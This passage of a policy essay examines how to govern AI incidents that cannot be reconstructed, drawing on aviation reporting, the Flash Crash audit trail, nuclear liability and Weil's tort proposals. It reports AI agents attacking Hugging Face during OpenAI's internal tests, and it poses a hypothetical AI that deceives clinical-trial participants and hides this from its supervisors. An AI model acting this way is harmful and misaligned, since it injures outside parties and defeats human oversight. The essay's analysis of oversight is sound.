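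*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Under the AI Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers attacks that began in internal tests. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. To prove such a failure, the Commission would have to examine how OpenAI prepared for its tests, but it would not need to find the person whose decision led to the attack.

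Bot Mutiny's tracker of incidents involving OpenAI's agents also lists a "Hugging Face lawsuit". Hugging Face could not use the EU's new product liability rules because it is a company, and even under California's new law OpenAI could dispute whether the attack was foreseeable. The liability framework that Sam Altman has suggested could simplify such claims if it imposed strict liability, because what OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June or 7 July would then matter much less.

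### Investigating by invitation

METR could investigate only with OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked or how OpenAI had handled its own inquiry. METR therefore provides independent evidence about what the agents did, but nearly everything the public knows about the human decisions comes from OpenAI.

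OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report and let METR quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning verbatim. METR took no payment apart from the free credit, and says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and editing choices, but it stands by its findings. It has called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and allow independent investigations of the most serious ones, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes.

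Investigations like this also depend on employees who are willing to talk. METR spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", saying that they had broken its policies on sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three researchers fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. Whichever account is right, employees who think they could be fired for talking to METR will probably tell the next investigators less.

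## Governing failures that cannot be reconstructed

Suppose the evidence from the hospital is as bad as it could be. The vendor has overwritten the rules that were running that night, two of the agents influenced each other through a file nobody logged, and reruns of the scheduler rarely move the patient. It would still be clear who runs the system, but nobody could ever find out why this patient was on the list.

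### Accidents that no single decision explains

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that once a process starts, it has to finish within a certain time, so people have little chance to stop a small failure from spreading. According to the US health agency AHRQ's PSNet summary of the book, many health care organisations are complex in this sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

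Perrow's main example is Three Mile Island. Besides the stuck valve and the misleading light, maintenance workers had left two valves closed on the backup water supply, and a paper tag covered one of the lights that would have shown this. Each problem was unremarkable by itself. Perrow wrote, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

Investigators reconstructed that accident in detail, but Perrow's point is that even a complete account may contain no decision that explains the accident. Better logs would not solve this problem, which is separate from the problem of lost evidence.

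Researchers at Berkeley replied by studying organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They found that staff there looked hard for small failures, let whoever knew most make urgent decisions, and rewarded people for admitting mistakes. On one carrier, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land while the crew searched the deck, and publicly praised the sailor the next day.

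Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both sides for vague concepts and for confusing reliability with safety. A system can be unsafe even if every part reliably does what its designers specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also doubt that the Berkeley findings apply widely to complex, high-risk systems. Carrier crews can postpone a landing and have practised the same procedures for years, whereas the hospital's scheduler was using rules that were seven hours old.

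Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy applied Perrow's ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) infers from those ideas that severe incidents are inevitable over time, but this gives little indication of how often they will happen. A hospital could tolerate one inexplicable death in fifty years but not one a month. The rate of severe AI incidents depends partly on choices people can still make.

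### Learning without blaming anyone

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

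The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a confidential system for reporting near misses. It asked NASA to run the system because pilots would be reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. The system turned 50 in April 2026, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), and receives about 100,000 reports a year.

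NASA removes names from the reports before sharing what it learns. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, the FAA may not use a report to take action against anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA discovers a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it will waive the penalty only if the violation was unintentional and did not reveal that the person is unqualified. NASA (2021) adds that the person must have reported the violation within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years.

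American law also separates accident investigations from lawsuits. The U.S. Code bars the use of NTSB reports in damages claims. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), this ban covers the report containing the board's conclusions, including the probable cause. Victims can still use the facts that individual investigators recorded, but they have to persuade a jury themselves that someone was at fault.

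Comparing similar accidents has sometimes helped investigators explain one they could not explain at first. In 1991 a Boeing 737 crashed near Colorado Springs, killing 25 people. Its flight recorder stored very little, and the NTSB could not determine the cause. Another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, and in 1996 the pilots of a third lost control of its rudder but landed safely. By comparing the three, investigators concluded that a jammed valve could make the rudder move the wrong way, and in 2001 the NTSB revised its findings on the first crash.

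The whole system's achievement is harder to judge. Between the Colgan Air crash in February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one person, but better aircraft and training also deserve credit. That month, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. In existing data that nobody had acted on in time, the NTSB found that helicopters and airliners had come dangerously close there 85 times in just over three years.

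Critics of blame-free inquiry fear that it lets careless people go unpunished. The exclusions in the aviation rules partly address this, but the worry is more serious for AI, because a company would often be the one asking for protection. A vendor could report a dangerous rule the day after a death and then claim that regulators may not punish it. It would be better to protect the engineer who makes the report and leave the vendor liable, just as airlines have to compensate passengers whatever their pilots tell NASA.

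Reports could still help when nobody can explain any individual failure. If 30 hospitals reported bad transfers within a day of a rule change, the vendor could start testing every change more carefully without knowing what caused any of the bad transfers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that reporting systems in fields such as aviation support both reviews of individual incidents and analysis across many incidents. But a pattern is easy to miss in a system that keeps changing. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) lists data updates and retraining among the points where things can go wrong, so each report would need to include which version was running.

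Companies also need a reason to report. The Future Society (2026) says that incentives for disclosing AI incidents are difficult to design, and finds that organisations inadequately document the systems they use. A pilot who reports a mistake may keep their licence, but a vendor that does so may mainly attract lawsuits.

### The Flash Crash and the record built after it

When a failure is hard to reconstruct, a society can sometimes respond by making the next one easier to trace. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell nearly 700 points in minutes, and the market recovered in less than 20 minutes. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says that nearly $1 trillion of value temporarily disappeared. Some shares fell to $1 while others rose above $100,000.

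Regulators published their findings on 30 September, almost five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They concluded that a mutual fund had used an algorithm to sell $4.1 billion of futures (contracts to trade at an agreed price on a later date) in about 20 minutes. Other firms' trading programs reacted to the sales and to one another, and the fall in prices spread from futures to shares.

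Scattered records caused most of the delay. The U.S. Senate's *Examining the Efficiency, Stability, and Integrity of the U.S. Capital Markets* (2011), the record of a hearing that December, describes 13 stock exchanges, more than 30 private trading networks and over 200 brokers that matched orders internally. The exchanges' data were often incomplete and did not identify the customers behind the trades. Senator Carl Levin showed the hearing a stack of paper almost five inches high, listing the orders, changes and cancellations for one company's shares in a single second. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told The Fiscal Times that it was "not acceptable" for her agency to be unable to reconstruct trading easily.

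The SEC tried to prevent another crash before it had the explanation. In June 2010 it approved automatic pauses in trading when an individual share's price moved too far too fast. Such a pause loosens the coupling between trading programs, whatever started the fall.

Regulators had access to good records of the futures market, but their published account of the 2010 flash crash left out Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' home in London. Bloomberg reports that the futures exchange had warned Sarao over several years, and that its chairman said it kept a complete audit trail of every order. British police arrested Sarao in 2015. American prosecutors said that his fake orders had contributed to the crash, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel. Economists disagree about how much his orders contributed.

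In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single database that tracks each order for US shares and share options from start to finish. It approved the plan in 2016, and the exchanges finished building the system in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), the SEC expected the system to cost about $56 million a year, but the original 2025 budget was over $248 million. The designers had planned for 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion in 2024. Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* puts the cost of building it at more than $500 million. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, complains that the builders worked to a tight timetable without properly controlling the total cost.

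Investigators have used the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to catch people such as an asset manager's employee who tipped off a friend about his employer's large trades before they happened. The SEC says the scheme made at least $47 million. Better Markets argues that the CAT's cost is tiny compared with the industry's profits, which exceeded $75 billion before tax in 2024. It is less certain that the CAT would help explain another Flash Crash, because it does not cover futures and so would not have recorded the sale that regulators blamed for the first one.

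The record kept by the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has also shrunk. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that a court struck down the funding plan in July 2025. The SEC has removed customers' names, addresses and years of birth over concerns about privacy and hacking. In March 2026 it shortened the time the system must keep data, among other cuts that XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) says will save $50 million to $70 million a year. Better Markets objects that the CAT now deletes data after three years, although the SEC generally has five years to bring a fraud case.

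The 2026 budget is about $156 million. In November the SEC proposed taking over the system from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it and asking Congress to pay for it. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

A similar database for AI agents would probably be harder to build. Every share order has a price, a quantity and a time, while a hospital scheduler and a coding agent have little in common that a single format could record. A regulator could start with one industry, such as hospitals, and set the format before each vendor invents its own.

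### Choosing in advance who pays

The law can decide in advance which of several companies will pay if nobody can establish which one caused a harm. The EU's new product liability rules do this in part, through presumptions that can resolve uncertainty against the manufacturer. Nuclear law goes further. Under international conventions from the 1960s, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident even if it was not at fault, and victims generally cannot sue anyone else, including the company that built the reactor. The operator must also have insurance or other funds to pay claims. Someone who falls ill still has to show that radiation from the plant harmed them, but does not have to show which valve failed or who designed it.

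The American version is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) describes it as a bargain in which the law limits how much operators can owe and makes them insure themselves up to that limit, while society bears any loss beyond it. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, well within the limit.

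Fukushima was a much harder test. Japanese law puts no limit on an operator's liability, but the plant's owner, TEPCO, had only 120 billion yen of cover for each site. Compensation has passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times that amount. Making one company liable spared victims from having to work out whom to sue, but TEPCO could pay them only with government support.

In the hospital case, a similar law might make the hospital pay whenever a transfer by its agents contributes to a death and nobody can reconstruct the decision. The main objection is that the hospital cannot rewrite the scheduler, and a vendor that nobody can sue has less reason to improve it. The hospital could require the vendor to reimburse it under their contract, but a small hospital may lack the bargaining power. Making the vendor liable might be better, since the vendor decides whether to save old rules.

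Compulsory insurance could reward good records. If an insurer charged £400,000 a year to cover a scheduler whose decisions investigators could replay, and £700,000 if they could not, the vendor would have a reason to spend up to £300,000 a year on making replay possible. But insurers set prices largely from past claims, and they have few for systems that rewrite themselves. They also rely on accidents happening at different times. One bad update could cause deaths in 200 hospitals on the same night, and the insurer would face all the claims at once.

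### Keeping some systems out of some jobs

Perrow thought society should give up nuclear power because its accidents could be catastrophic and there were other ways to make electricity. He was willing to tolerate air travel and chemical plants but wanted them improved. A regulator could treat AI agents the same way and forbid those whose decisions nobody can reconstruct, but only in jobs where failures are serious and there is a reasonable alternative.

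Requiring that failures be reconstructable could do serious harm. In an invented example, 60 patients a year die avoidably under a hospital's old procedure. An opaque scheduler would reduce this to 40, and a simpler one that engineers can replay would reduce it to 48. Requiring the simpler scheduler would therefore lead to eight more deaths in the first year. If replaying mistakes let the engineers lower the annual number of deaths by another five each year, while the opaque scheduler never improved, the simpler one would be safer from the third year, and 190 patients would die over five years instead of 200. If the engineers learned nothing from the replays, the requirement would lead to 40 more deaths over those five years.

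Medicine already accepts some treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, because experience and trials showed that patients usually recovered. This is a good argument against demanding an explanation for every AI system, but an AI system, unlike an anaesthetic, may change after it has been tested. A hospital could reasonably allow an opaque scheduler that has passed a trial, provided its rules stay fixed until the next trial.

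Limiting what an agent may do often sacrifices less than banning it. Medsker and Virmani note that agents already delete databases and advise patients, and that people cannot simply take back a wrong output. The hospital could let the scheduler arrange bed cleaning by itself but require a doctor to confirm each move out of intensive care. It could also keep the old bed empty for an hour after each move, so that a patient who got worse could return. With ten moves a day, this would use ten bed-hours, less than half of one bed's daily capacity. But if an emergency patient needed the bed immediately, staff would have to skip the delay, possibly when it mattered most.

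### When the harm is too large to pay for

All these responses assume that society can recover from the failure and learn from it. Some people worry that AI could, for example, help terrorists make a biological weapon, and so cause much more harm than any company could pay for. Liability does little to deter a company from taking such a risk, because the company can lose no more than it has.

Suppose a company worth $2 billion runs a system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A safety measure that costs $20 million a year would remove the risk, so society would be better off if the company bought it. But the company would go bankrupt after losing $2 billion, so the risk costs it an average of only $2 million a year. Buying the measure would leave it $18 million a year worse off.

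Weil proposes making companies pay earlier, when a smaller failure reveals the larger risk. In one example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court orders the usual $10 million in compensation, but it also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which the court divides among the participants as punitive damages (payments beyond what the victim lost), so each receives a further $20 million.

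These sums deter the company enough only if every such system causes a smaller accident that ends in court. If only one in ten did, the company would pay an average of $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion. The court would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference, and many companies could not pay that either.

Weil admits that courts would have to change their practice. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. Legislation could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not necessarily the constitutional limit on the size of awards.

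Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think that liability should play only a supporting role. They argue that it cannot deal adequately with very large harms, that courts may adapt too slowly, and that some developers will underestimate the risk and take it anyway. Weil replies that legislatures could set clear rules in advance and require more insurance for more dangerous models. A developer could then release a system only if it persuaded an insurer that the system was safe or set aside enough of its own money. Under such a law, insurers would in effect decide which systems people could use, and they may know little more about the risk of a catastrophe than anyone else.

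The proposal depends on smaller accidents happening first. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that it fails for risks that are unlikely to produce such accidents, and that it is weak against governments and against foreign companies with no assets to seize. Companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. A comment in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* acknowledges this problem and suggests basing the damages on how closely the risk of small accidents is linked to the risk of catastrophe.

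Courts would struggle to measure that link if they could not trace the failure. Weil thinks a jury can estimate the danger better than a regulator because the way the system failed provides new information. In the clinical trial, the jury knows that the system lied to its supervisors. But if the hospital's investigators cannot find out why the scheduler moved the patient, a jury cannot tell whether the death resulted from an ordinary mistake or was a sign of something much worse.

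### Acting before the harm

Weil's argument that regulators have to act on less information than juries works well for ordinary accidents but is much weaker for a catastrophe, because waiting for better information could mean waiting until it has happened. Proposals from 2026 include testing by outsiders, evaluators who work inside AI laboratories, and a public body to investigate AI incidents.

Outside testers can look for dangerous abilities before a model's release without tracing any past decision, but they will miss problems that appear only after people start using the model. Their tests may also come too late, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model.

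Evaluators inside the laboratory could have seen the earlier warnings and questioned the decision to restart testing on 7 July. To be useful, they would need the power to delay a test and protection from being fired by the company they were evaluating. Over time they might befriend the people they were supposed to check, a problem Thompson raised about reviewers inside any organisation.

An incident investigator would start work after the harm, but could help prevent similar incidents. Unlike METR at OpenAI, a public investigator with legal powers could choose its own questions and demand documents. It could not recover rules that a vendor had already deleted, so the law would also have to require companies to preserve the models, rules and logs involved in a serious incident, much as airliners must carry flight recorders.

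Companies can decide some of these matters themselves. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the riskiest models should assign four jobs in advance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026): overseeing risks, owning them, providing support and monitoring, and checking that the arrangements work. The company must also give the people in these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. If an evaluator warned that a test was dangerous, the owner of the risk would have to decide whether to stop it. If the test continued, investigators could later ask the owner why, even if nobody could explain what the agents did next.
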